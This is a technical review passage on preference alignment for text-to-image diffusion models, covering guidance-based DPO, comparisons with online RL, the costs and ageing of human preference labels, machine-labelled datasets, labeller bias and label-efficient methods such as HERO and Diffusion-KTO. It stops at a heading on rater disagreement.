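Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) argue in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* that large-scale DPO overfits its preference pairs and generalises poorly. In a toy test, they trained a small diffusion model to favour four of eight clusters of points. Its output deviated from the ideal distribution and, after long training, collapsed onto part of it.

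Their remedy trains the generator only lightly with DPO and strengthens the effect during sampling. At each denoising step, preference-guided diffusion (PGD) predicts

ε_ref + w · (ε_DPO − ε_ref)

where ε is the predicted noise. Setting w = 1 gives the DPO model and a larger w exaggerates what it learned, just as classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt. A contrastive version, cPGD, fine-tunes one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, then uses the difference between their predictions.

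The table gives the percentage of images that beat the untrained model's. The averages cover six automatic scores and two sets of prompts. The last column shows the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, on Pick-a-Pic prompts. SPO is a hybrid that trains extra reward models online during DPO.

| Method | SD 1.5, average | SDXL, average | SDXL, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
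| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8 | 65.2 | 61.6 |
| MaPO | – | 60.8 | 50.2 |
| PGD | 63.7 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| cPGD | 68.8 | 70.8 | 64.9 |
| SPO | 61.0 | 76.9 | 33.3 |

PGD beat Diffusion-DPO on SDXL but not on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while cPGD beat it on both. Diffusion-KTO, which learns from single yes-or-no labels, did slightly better than cPGD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 69.9. PGD and cPGD also beat DPO when SDXL was trained on the full, newer HPDv3 dataset. The HPSv3 score rose from 7.08 to 10.07 with PGD, 9.24 with cPGD and 8.26 with DPO.

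These results fit the overfitting explanation but don't isolate overfitting as the cause, because the guided models also used a much lower learning rate than the original Diffusion-DPO. Guidance samples roughly from p_ref · exp(w · r_imp/β), which has the same effect as dividing β by w, so it magnifies errors in the implicit reward along with real preferences. Accordingly, scores rose until w was about 6 and then fell, and they fell less for models trained for fewer steps. PGD also doubles the computation needed to generate an image, unless the developer trains a single model to reproduce the guided predictions.

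### DPO against online reinforcement learning

*Flow-GRPO* makes the most direct comparison in an appendix. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, with PickScore and GenEval as the rewards, and changed only the update rule. Every method generated groups of the same size. Flow-GRPO learned from the whole group, while DPO used the highest-scoring image as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Offline DPO took all its images from the original model, while online DPO updated the generating model every 40 steps.

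Flow-GRPO reached clearly higher rewards than both online and offline DPO on both tasks. Online DPO outperformed offline DPO, so fresh images seem to account for part of the gap between Flow-GRPO and offline DPO. However, online DPO collapsed when β was too small. Old samples also cause problems in reinforcement learning, where *OP-GRPO* (2026) reports that simply reusing them makes training unstable. Online methods have since improved. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a GenEval score of 0.97 after 3,800 steps for TempFlow-GRPO, a later relative of Flow-GRPO, compared with 0.95 after 5,600 steps for Flow-GRPO itself.

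The comparison provides little evidence about reward hacking. The same reward was used to rank DPO's training pairs and to score the results, so DPO could learn the reward's errors from the labels, and the method that optimised the reward hardest was bound to score best. A fair test would train DPO directly on human preference pairs, train a reward model on the same pairs for reinforcement learning, and have people judge the images.

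SPO's results in the table above hint at what such a test might show. Its SDXL model had by far the highest average and beat the untrained model on HPSv3 for 96 per cent of Pick-a-Pic prompts. But it won on CLIP score for only a third of prompts, which suggests that its images matched their prompts less well than before training. Diffusion-DPO gained less on the preference scores but won on CLIP for 62 per cent of prompts. The two models came from different teams with different training settings, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the part of the argument that still holds, which is that without a reward model to score new images, DPO gains less and may also exploit less.

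## What human preference labels cost

Reward models and DPO both learn from people's comparisons of images. One comparison costs a few cents, but developers collect hundreds of thousands. They also need prompts, images, and a way to train and check the raters. As generators improve, labels on older images become less useful, so developers have to collect new ones.

### From prompt to checked label

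Researchers have to select or clean prompts before anyone rates an image. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started with a public collection of 1.8 million user prompts, used a program to pick 10,000 varied ones, and ended up with valid annotations for 8,878. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that 28.5 per cent of the prompts in the same collection contained "artstation", the name of an art website, and that some prompts were contradictory. It used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts as plain sentences.

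Making the images is cheap. For *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) generated about 240,000 images with four models. They put the cost, including automatic labels, at about $200, or less than a tenth of a cent per image.

Rater time costs much more. Five studies report what they paid people to judge images: *D2C* (2021), *Mutual Information Divergence* (2022), *DALL-Eval* (2022), *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) and *GenEval* (2023). The table gives the price of each judgement and the time the pay allows for it.

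| Study | Task | Price | Hourly pay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mutual Information Divergence* | Rate one image from 1 to 4 | 1 cent | About $5 | 7.5 seconds |
| *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* | Answer one multiple-choice question | 2 cents | $16 | 4.5 seconds |
| *DALL-Eval* | Rate one image's match with its text | 2.2 cents | $12 | 6.6 seconds |
| *D2C* | Choose between two images | 2.5 cents | $6 | 15 seconds |
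| *GenEval* | Answer several questions about one image | 60 cents, with fees | About $15 | 1–2 minutes |

The low prices depend on quick decisions. A rater with five or ten seconds can pick the prettier image but can't check it against every detail of a long prompt, so cheap labels may poorly predict what people would choose if they looked carefully.

Hourly pay also varies about tenfold. Wu and colleagues paid annotators 20 yuan an hour, a little under $3, and checkers 25 yuan, according to the checklist in their paper. *BiVLC* (2024) reports $12, the rate recommended by the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports $30.

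Developers can get more comparisons per hour by asking annotators for rankings. For the training part of HPD v2, the dataset behind HPS v2, one annotator ranked each of 107,515 groups of four images. Each ranking yields six comparisons, or 645,090 in total. If a ranking took two minutes, wages would total about 72,000 yuan (roughly $10,000), or 1.6 cents per comparison. But six comparisons from one ranking hold less information than six separate votes, because four images have only 24 possible orders, while six votes have 64 possible outcomes.

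Reliable labels require several raters when two images are close in quality. In HPD v2's test set, two annotators agreed 93 per cent of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. They agreed only 65 per cent of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. If all pairs of one kind are equally hard, a single rater picks the image that most people prefer 96 per cent of the time for the GLIDE pairs and 78 per cent for the Stable Diffusion pairs. Reaching 95 per cent for the latter would take seven raters per pair. Pairs from a single modern generator are often close too, so reliable labels for them are likely to cost more.

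Recruiting annotators and checking their work also takes effort. Wu and colleagues tested applicants for HPD v2 by having each rank 300 groups of images, and hired 61 per cent of the applicants. Hiring 50 annotators at that rate means testing about 82 people, who would rank about 24,600 groups in total, nearly a quarter of the number in the training set. Seven checkers then reviewed at least a tenth of the tasks. For ImageReward, inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones to other annotators, and the whole job took two months.

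### The main datasets

The table lists the main public datasets and marks those from before 2025 as historical. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) presents MHP, in which people judged images on beauty, match with the prompt, detail and overall quality. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) presents RichHF-18K, which contains scores instead of comparisons. *ImageDoctor* (2025) reports that RichHF-18K's 27 annotators also marked regions of the images.

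| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Who rated | Which generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 2023 (historical) | 136,892 | Annotators from a professional company | Stable Diffusion |
| Pick-a-Pic | 2023 (historical) | 583,747 in version 1; about 959,000 in version 2 | Unpaid users of a web app | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, SDXL variants |
| HPD v2 | 2023 (historical) | 798,090 | 57 paid annotators, including 7 checkers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2; five others for testing only; real photos |
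| RichHF-18K | 2023 (historical) | None; about 18,000 scored images | 27 annotators, three per image | Those in Pick-a-Pic |
| MHP | 2024 (historical) | 918,315 | Crowd workers | Diffusion, autoregressive and older GAN models |
| HPDv3 | 2025 | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators per pair; Midjourney users | 16 models, including FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3 and Kolors; real photos |
| HPDv3++ | 2026 | About 212,000 | Human annotators | Qwen-Image |

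The counts aren't directly comparable. Most of the preferences in HPD v2 come from rankings, MHP and HPDv3++ count judgements of separate qualities, and many of HPDv3's pairs took at least nine votes each.

### Estimates at five cents a comparison

Karthik and colleagues put the cost of Pick-a-Pic v2 at nearly $50,000. At an assumed price of $0.05 per comparison, its 959,000 preferences would cost about the same, $47,950. The raters were volunteers, so the figure is an estimate of what the same labels would cost from hired raters.

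The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price per comparison. At the 2.5 cents that *D2C* reports, the total would be about $24,000. If raters spent a minute on each pair and earned $30 an hour, each comparison would cost 50 cents and the total would be about $480,000.

Having several people rate each pair multiplies the cost. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used 9 to 19 raters per pair for HPDv3's hired annotation. At five cents a rating, labeling one million pairs this way would cost an estimated $450,000 to $950,000. The real cost of HPDv3 could be lower, because some of its labels came free from Midjourney users, or higher, because the team also paid for ratings of pairs that it later discarded for low agreement.

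More labels don't always improve accuracy much. When Xu and colleagues increased ImageReward's training data from about 1,000 prompts to 8,000, its accuracy rose from 63.1 to 65.1 per cent. At five cents a comparison, the additional labels would cost about $5,400.

### Why labels age

Preference labels on old images may be of little help in predicting which of two newer images people will prefer, because the newer images have different flaws. The old labels do not become wrong, since people who preferred one picture of a bicycle to another in 2023 probably still would.

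ImageReward's annotators found body problems, such as distorted or duplicated limbs, in about 21 per cent of images, averaged over prompt categories. A reward model trained on such images can predict many votes by detecting obvious errors. If a newer generator rarely makes those errors, people choose between its images based on subtler details, such as a slightly implausible shadow or the texture of skin, which the reward model has had little training to judge.

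A preference model can sometimes accurately judge images from a generator that was absent from its training data. HPS v2 was trained without images from GLIDE or VQGAN+CLIP, but HPD v2's test set includes both. When comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GLIDE, HPS v2 agreed with people's choices 96.5 per cent of the time, more often than two annotators agreed with each other (92.2 per cent). For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQGAN+CLIP, it agreed with people only 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.9 per cent between annotators. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts its images until CLIP scores them highly, and HPS v2 is a retrained CLIP, so it may have inherited CLIP's tendency to score them highly. The kind of flaw in the images seems to matter more than whether the generator is new.

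Karthik and colleagues point out that the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 are 512 pixels wide, while recent generators produce images 1,024 pixels wide. The scoring model HPS v2 shrinks its input to 224 pixels a side, so one input pixel covers about 21 pixels of a newer image. Small defects disappear at that size, and training the model on new labels alone wouldn't let it detect them.

Old images can limit DPO more than old labels do. Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL with DPO on several sets of image pairs and measured how well each resulting model followed long prompts. SDXL scored 74.7 before DPO and 76.7 after training on Pick-a-Pic v2's human labels. Training on images from newer generators, labelled by a version of HPS v2, raised the score to 78.0. That reward model had learned from labels collected in 2023, so those labels were still useful for judging newer images. Even random labels on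 the newer images raised the score to 75.7, about half the gain from the human labels on older ones. These are automatic scores, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from the newer images.

Wu and colleagues expected their labels to become outdated, and said they would update HPD v2 if HPS v2 stopped matching people's preferences on images from new generators. Yet researchers still use preference labels from 2023. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes training on the first version of Pick-a-Pic, and *FestDPO* (2026) uses the second.

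### Renewing the labels: HPSv3++

*HPSv3++* (June 2026) describes an attempt to update the reward model HPSv3. The team wrote or collected about 185,000 prompts and made six images for each with Qwen-Image, a generator whose images were not in HPSv3's training data. Annotators compared pairs of these images on how well each followed the prompt and how good it looked. Both images in a pair came from the same generator, as they do in reinforcement learning.

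The annotators produced about 145,000 labels for text-following and 164,000 for aesthetics. The team dropped labels that contradicted the predictions of both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model, which left 95,000 and 117,000. At five cents each, the original labels would cost about $15,450, or 7.3 cents per label kept.

This filter removed almost a third of the human labels. Many were probably mistakes, but some may have recorded differences that HPSv3 can't detect, which the new labels were meant to capture. The test pairs went through the same filter, so they also lack cases in which human labels contradicted both models.

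Training had two stages. In the first, the team moved HPSv3 to a newer network and trained it on the new labels while protecting what it had learned from the old ones. At each step, the program calculates one gradient from new pairs, g_new, and another from old pairs, g_old. If they point in conflicting directions, it replaces the new gradient with

g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / ‖g_old‖²] · g_old

This removes the part of the update that would raise the loss on the old pairs.

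The second stage makes the score depend on the generator's capability and on how far its preference training has gone. A small added network, the capability encoder, estimates capability from the image, and the developer enters the training stage as a number. The team trained this version on labelled pairs and on unlabelled images from four generators, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image, including versions saved during reinforcement learning. For the unlabelled images, one loss term rewards a wide spread of scores within each group, and another favours a larger increase in spread for stronger generators and later stages. Further terms preserve the order of the groups and keep the scores from becoming extreme.

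HPSv3++ reached 76.3 per cent accuracy on GenAI-Bench, up from 70.8 for HPSv3. It was slightly less accurate than HPSv3 on two older datasets, scoring 66.0 per cent against 66.8 on ImageReward's and 70.5 against 72.2 on Pick-a-Pic. The next table shows what each step contributed.

| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++, aesthetics | HPDv3++, text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 on the newer network | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
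| After stage 1 (new labels) | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After stage 2 (full HPSv3++) | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

On the same network, the new labels raised accuracy on Qwen-Image pairs by 7.5 points for aesthetics and 12.4 for text-following. Compared with the original HPSv3, text-following rose by 6.5 points and aesthetics by only 0.2, while accuracy on HPDv3 fell slightly. The gain of almost 10 points on HPDv3 came from the second stage.

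It isn't clear why that stage helped so much. Spreading the scores apart can't explain the gain by itself, because doubling every score doubles the spread without changing any ranking. Knowing the generator's level may not explain it either. When the team first trained the capability encoder to recognise generators and then froze it, accuracy on HPDv3 was only 77.8 per cent. The best result came from an encoder that started with random weights and could learn anything useful. The paper is also inconsistent about which labelled pairs this stage used. They are the aesthetic pairs from HPDv3++ in the text, but pairs from HPDv3 in a figure caption. If the caption is right, training again on HPDv3 could explain part of the gain on its test set.

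The human evaluation is more encouraging. The team trained Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO twice, changing only the reward model, and 12 people compared the resulting images on 100 prompts. They preferred the images from the HPSv3++ run 77.5 per cent of the time. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't separate the value of the new labels from that of the second stage.

### Paid raters and users' choices

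A company that runs an image service can record its users' choices instead of paying raters. At five cents each, the roughly 5 million votes used to build the Arena reward model would cost $250,000. The company still has to generate images, run the site and remove bad data.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built such a service for research, described in *Pick-a-Pic* (2023). Users typed a prompt and chose between two images, and the app replaced the rejected image with a new one. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices, an average of about 150 each. The team recruited them through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, limited the number of choices per person, and banned users who voted implausibly fast.

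These users knew what they wanted from their prompts, while a hired rater can only guess. When the researchers' friends and colleagues tried to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0 per cent. Random guessing scored 56.8 per cent because of how the test counted ties. Some of the disagreement between raters and users must come from ordinary differences in taste, but some reflects intentions that the prompt didn't express.

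The drawback is that users decide what the dataset covers. Wu and colleagues found that 35 per cent of Pick-a-Pic's examples used prompts that appeared more than 50 times. With paid raters, a developer can choose the prompts, ask for several votes on the same pair, and have a new generator's images labelled before its release. The developer can also tell raters how to weigh one quality against another, so paid labels partly reflect the developer's instructions. HPD v2's guidelines rank a clean, attractive image above a badly distorted one that matches the prompt better, while ImageReward's rank the less toxic image first.

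Services also record different kinds of choice:

- Midjourney users pick one of four images made from their own prompt. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 images with such choices from Discord, the chat platform where people used the generator. If all came in sets of four, about 83,000 choices would give 249,000 pairs. The sample favours artists and hobbyists, and it includes no comparisons with other generators.
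- Picsart's labels, which are based on reuse, show that an image was useful, but they also depend on how many people saw it.
- Arena's blind votes compare generators directly, but they come only from people who choose to visit a site for testing them.

The other difference is that outside researchers can hire raters if they have the money, but they can't count on getting a company's logs. Kirstain and colleagues note that usually only companies can collect preferences on this scale, which keeps the data from the public. They released their own data, though, and Midjourney users' choices were visible on Discord.

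Neither kind of dataset includes enough information about its raters. Wu and colleagues report their annotators' ages, genders and education (37 of the 57 were between 25 and 35), but they didn't record who gave which label. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user codes to model the preferences of the dataset's 631 most active users separately, but the codes don't show who those users are or whom they represent.

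## Doing with fewer human labels

Developers can collect fewer human labels by having machines label images or by getting more information from each human judgement. People often confuse these approaches. Machine labelling removes the cost of having people rate image pairs but adds no new human judgements, whereas asking people better questions still collects new judgements at a lower total cost.

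### A preference dataset for $206

In 2024, Karthik and colleagues built Syn-Pic, a preference dataset with no new human labels. They took 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 and generated one image per prompt with each of four models (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade). They then ranked the four images for each prompt using HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, ImageReward and VQAScore. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model outputs "yes" to the question of whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Generating the 232,000 images cost about $186, and scoring them cost less than $20.

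Each image faces three others under five scores, which makes 15 comparisons. The share it wins, φ, determines its rank. RankDPO, the training method, applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to all six pairs for a prompt and multiplies the loss for images i and j by

|2^φᵢ − 2^φⱼ| · |1/log(1 + rankᵢ) − 1/log(1 + rankⱼ)|

If the four images win 15, 9, 5 and 1 comparisons, the pair containing the best and worst images gets about 16 times the weight of the middle pair, so training concentrates on clear differences.

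The table shows SDXL's results on long prompts. The prompt-following score is the percentage of questions drawn from the prompt that a vision model marks as satisfied. Another model rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

| Images and labels | Method | Prompt-following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.7 | 0.72 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2, human labels | DPO | 76.7 | 0.74 |
| Syn-Pic, random labels | DPO | 75.7 | 0.74 |
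| Syn-Pic, HPSv2.1 | DPO | 78.0 | 0.83 |
| Syn-Pic, five scores | DPO | 78.8 | 0.81 |
| Syn-Pic, five scores | RankDPO | 79.3 | 0.81 |
| SDXL's own images, machine labels | RankDPO | 78.4 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the team replaced the four generators with SDXL alone and varied only the starting noise. SDXL kept about four fifths of the improvement in prompt-following but lost most of the improvement in visual quality. The model therefore learned a good deal about matching the prompt from the machine labels, while its gains in visual quality came mostly from training on other generators' images. RankDPO's weights improved on ordinary DPO by less than half a point.

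People who compared images for 450 prompts also preferred the RankDPO version of SDXL to both the original and the version trained on Pick-a-Pic v2. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved too, from 0.70 to 0.74 on GenEval, although its developers had already trained it on 3 million human preferences.

Developers have since used machine labelling for production models such as Z-Image, whose developers had people check the labels. But developers still collect human labels too, as they did for HPSv3 and HPSv3++.

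### Labels without a preference model

A general vision-language model can label pairs by following written instructions. The developer shows it both images, asks which is better, repeats the question with the images swapped, and drops any pair for which the model picks a different image the second time. Karthik and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would have cost over $450 just to process Syn-Pic's images, more than 20 times the cost of computing their five scores. However, a vision-language model's labels can reflect knowledge that preference votes may not contain, such as how to spell a word on a shop sign.

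Other pairs need no judge, because the developer makes one image worse on purpose. The developer can blur a good image, or generate one image from the full prompt and another from a version that leaves out a detail, such as a blue door. These labels are nearly always right, but the model learns only the contrast that the developer built in. If every rejected image has the same blur, the model may learn only to avoid that blur.

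A developer can also assume that the stronger of two generators made the better image. This assumption is safest when one generator is much stronger, but a modern generator learns little from such image pairs.

Self-play trains a generator against its own earlier versions. SPIN-Diffusion (2024) treats an image from a hand-picked collection as preferred and an image from the latest saved version of the generator as rejected. It trains a new version with a DPO-style loss, using the saved version as the reference model, then repeats this with the new version's images.

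Suppose half the images in the collection have plain backgrounds, compared with 10 per cent of the generator's. With unlimited data, each round of self-play multiplies the generator's odds of a plain background by the ratio of the collection's odds to the generator's, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 2, the share rises from 10 to 25 per cent in the first round, then to 37 per cent, and approaches 50. Self-play therefore has the same target as fine-tuning on the collection, so its results are limited by the quality of those images, which people still have to choose.

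### How results depend on the labeller

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine scoring models as labellers for inpainting, which fills in missing parts of an image. A generator filled each gap 16 times, and the highest- and lowest-scoring results became a preference pair. The study then ran DPO with the same settings for every labeller. It also tested random labels and an ensemble that ranked images by their average rank under all nine models.

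GPT-4 rated the trained generators' images for beauty, coherence and match with the prompt. The table gives its scores for two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on the test sets BrushBench and EditBench.

| Labeller | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
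| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

PickScore was the best labeller for BrushNet and HPSv2 was the best for FLUX.1 Fill, but each did little for the other model. The researchers attribute this to the labellers' biases. HPSv2 tends to give higher scores to bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore tends to give them to dim, simple and muted ones. BrushNet's images are already vivid, so PickScore's bias tones them down and HPSv2's bias exaggerates their vividness. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images, and HPSv2's bias makes them more vivid.

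The differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small. Random labels moved its score by as much as 0.4 points, so PickScore's gains there may be noise. The comparison also assumes that GPT-4 is a fair judge, as the researchers acknowledge.

Adding more machine labels didn't always help. As the team added pairs labelled by HPSv2, scores from other reward models rose, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. The ensemble did better, probably because averaging cancels some of its members' biases. An ensemble is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which bias suits the generator.

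### What a machine labeller can't supply

A labeller trained on human votes can't supply preferences missing from those votes. If its score doesn't respond to skin texture, its labels for two portraits that differ only in texture are arbitrary, and collecting more of them reveals nothing more about which texture people prefer. If the score favours waxy skin, the labels train the generator to produce it. Machine labels also pass on other biases of reward models, such as scoring typical images above correct ones.

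One argument for machine labelling is that new images add information even when the labeller has learned nothing new. Old votes may show that people dislike extra fingers, but not which prompts make the current generator draw them. Scoring new images applies the old preference to the generator's current mistakes. In the run on SDXL's own images, labels from existing models improved prompt-following by 3.7 points, which supports this argument.

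Combining labellers also helps, as long as they make different errors. If five labellers are each right on 75 per cent of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 90 per cent. But if all five are wrong on the same 15 per cent of pairs, the majority can be right on at most 85 per cent. For SDXL, using five scores instead of one raised prompt-following by 0.8 points and slightly lowered visual quality.

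These replies justify using machine labels for preferences that people have already expressed, or that a vision-language model can work out from a written rule. The objection still stands when a new generator introduces a flaw that the labeller can't detect, or when tastes change, so a developer needs people for those cases.

### Choosing which pairs to use

Filtering keeps the most useful pairs from a dataset that people have already labelled. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, kept 5,000 of about 850,000 Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs. Their method, FiFA, gives each pair the score

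|r(c, A) − r(c, B)| + 0.5 · q(c) + 0.5 · log d(c)

Here r is PickScore, q is a language model's rating of the prompt's clarity and safety from 0 to 10, and d is the prompt's distance from a near neighbour in the dataset. FiFA therefore favours marked differences between images, clear and safe prompts, and unusual subjects. A limit on the number of pairs per prompt prevents a few popular prompts from dominating.

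DPO on the filtered pairs took 18 GPU hours for SDXL, compared with 1,760 for the full dataset. On 400 prompts, annotators preferred images from the model trained on filtered pairs overall 54.8 per cent of the time and those from the model trained on the full dataset 37.0 per cent. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, keeping more than 5,000 pairs lowered PickScore, and choosing the pairs with the smallest differences gave the worst result. The filtered runs also used different batch sizes and learning rates, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole improvement.

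FiFA saves computing time but not human labels, because PickScore was already trained on the full set of votes. Its rule also doesn't help a developer choose which new pairs to show people, because it selects pairs with large score differences, and the reward model can already predict people's answers for those.

Active selection starts with unlabelled pairs of images and asks people to compare the pairs the reward model is uncertain about. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one vote gives about a score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater chooses image A. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so a vote on an evenly balanced pair gives about five times as much information as a vote on a nearly certain one.

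However, a prediction of 50 per cent can mean either that the model has too little data or that people are evenly split. To tell which, a developer can train several reward models on different samples of the votes. If three models predict that 10, 50 and 90 per cent of people will choose image A, human votes would settle the disagreement. If all three predict 50 per cent, more votes will probably confirm an even split.

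Uncertain pairs suit reward model training because their labels add information the model lacks, whereas DPO benefits from FiFA's clear pairs, whose labels are less likely to be wrong.

### Feedback from one person

A person can also guide the generator while it trains. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, one prompt at a time. In each round:

- The generator makes a batch of 64 or 128 images, and one person marks each as good or bad and picks the best.
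- A small network learns to place good images close to the best one and bad images farther away.
- Each image's closeness to the best one becomes its reward, and DDPO, the reinforcement learning method, updates the generator.
- The next batch starts from noise close to the noise behind the good images, with extra weight on the best.

The closeness score provides more information than a yes-or-no label because it also ranks the images within each group. On a prompt about a narcissus and its reflection, HERO succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the researchers used the yes-or-no labels directly as rewards.

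For the prompt "1 hand", 1,152 labels raised the share of normal-looking hands from 11.9 to 34.2 per cent. D3PO, an earlier method, reached 33.3 per cent with about 5,000 labels, according to its own paper. On four other prompts, each run used 512 labels.

| Task | Before training | Rewritten prompt | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 81% |
| Black cat inside a box | 42% | 37% | 75% |
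| Narcissus and its reflection | 41% | 28% | 91% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41% | 94% | Over 99% |

For the mountain view, having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt worked nearly as well without any human labels. The people who gave the feedback also judged whether the images succeeded, so other people might rate them differently. Starting from noise that has already produced good images also makes the images less varied, so part of the success may come from repeating a good composition.

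At a cent per label, the 512 labels for one difficult prompt cost only about $5, but treating all 58,000 Syn-Pic prompts this way would take almost 30 million labels. Some improvements carry over to related prompts. Training on one prompt to reduce nudity raised the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts from 57.5 to 87.0 per cent. HERO therefore works best for correcting a specific fault, while general preference training needs labels across many prompts.

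### Single yes-or-no labels

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) introduces Diffusion-KTO, which learns from likes and dislikes of single images. Like DPO, it uses the ratio of an image's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It raises this ratio for liked images and lowers it for disliked ones, relative to a baseline. A curved utility function determines how much each further change counts. The method doesn't need two images for the same prompt, so a company can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks its service already collects.

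Diffusion-KTO did better than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in tests by Jiang and colleagues. This shows that labels on individual images can train a generator well, but not how many labels this approach saves.

When most images are good, single labels can be less efficient than comparisons. Suppose people like image A 90 per cent of the time and image B 80 per cent. The difference reaches twice its standard error after about 100 labels on each image. The odds of a like are 9 to 1 for A and 4 to 1 for B. If the ratio of these odds also predicts direct comparisons, people choose A over B with odds of 9 to 4, or 69 per cent of the time, and about 23 comparisons give equally strong evidence. Earlier studies paid 1 cent for a rating and 2.5 cents for a comparison. At those prices, the 200 single labels would cost $2.00 and the 23 comparisons about 58 cents. Diffusion-KTO therefore has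 the greatest advantage when its single labels come from clicks that are free to collect.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, tested whether money is better spent on human or synthetic preference data. They studied small language models (OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters), not image generators. One model wrote the synthetic examples and another labelled them. The researchers estimated that each human-labelled example cost $1.30, a synthetic example of a helpful answer about 1 cent, and a synthetic summary 2 cents. So $400 bought about 300 human examples or 39,000 synthetic examples of helpfulness.

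Each model was trained on data bought with budgets from $100 to $1,000, with an additional $13,000 budget for human data. A language model then judged whether each trained model's answers beat reference answers, which gave a win rate. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or fell. For example, OLMo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at $1,000.

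Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at the $13,000 budget, where it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for OLMo. It never matched synthetic data on summaries. Splitting the $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally did no better than using the better source alone.

The quality of the human data also mattered. More labels from instructed annotators improved helpfulness, but training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse. The study used only one generator and one labeller for the synthetic data, so stronger models might raise the point at which its benefit levels off. Using a language model to judge the results may also favour synthetic data, although the judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

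Karthik and colleagues provide a partial counterpart for images. Syn-Pic's rankings yield 348,000 comparisons at about 0.06 cents each, while human comparisons cost five cents, roughly 85 times as much. The price gap is similar for text, where human examples cost about 67 times as much as synthetic ones for summarization and 127 times as much for helpfulness. But their experiment compares a $206 dataset with one that they price at about $48,000, so it doesn't show how the two would compare on equal budgets. The human labels were also at a disadvantage because they were on older images.

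A true equivalent would use the same new images for both human and machine labels. At five cents each, $206 would buy about 4,100 human comparisons, so researchers could train one generator on those and another on the full machine-labelled set. They would repeat this at larger budgets and have new raters compare the results. The inpainting runs give some reason to expect the gains from machine labels to level off for images too, since GPT-4's ratings fell as HPSv2 labelled more pairs. But those runs included none with human labels, so they don't show when human labels would start to give better results.

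## When raters disagree

People who compare the same two images often choose differently, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the disagreement. Preference training combines their votes into one score, so developers have to decide whether to discard a dissenting vote as a mistake or respect it as a preference. Developers can rarely tell which it is from the votes alone, because different causes can produce the same split.

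### Four sources of disagreement

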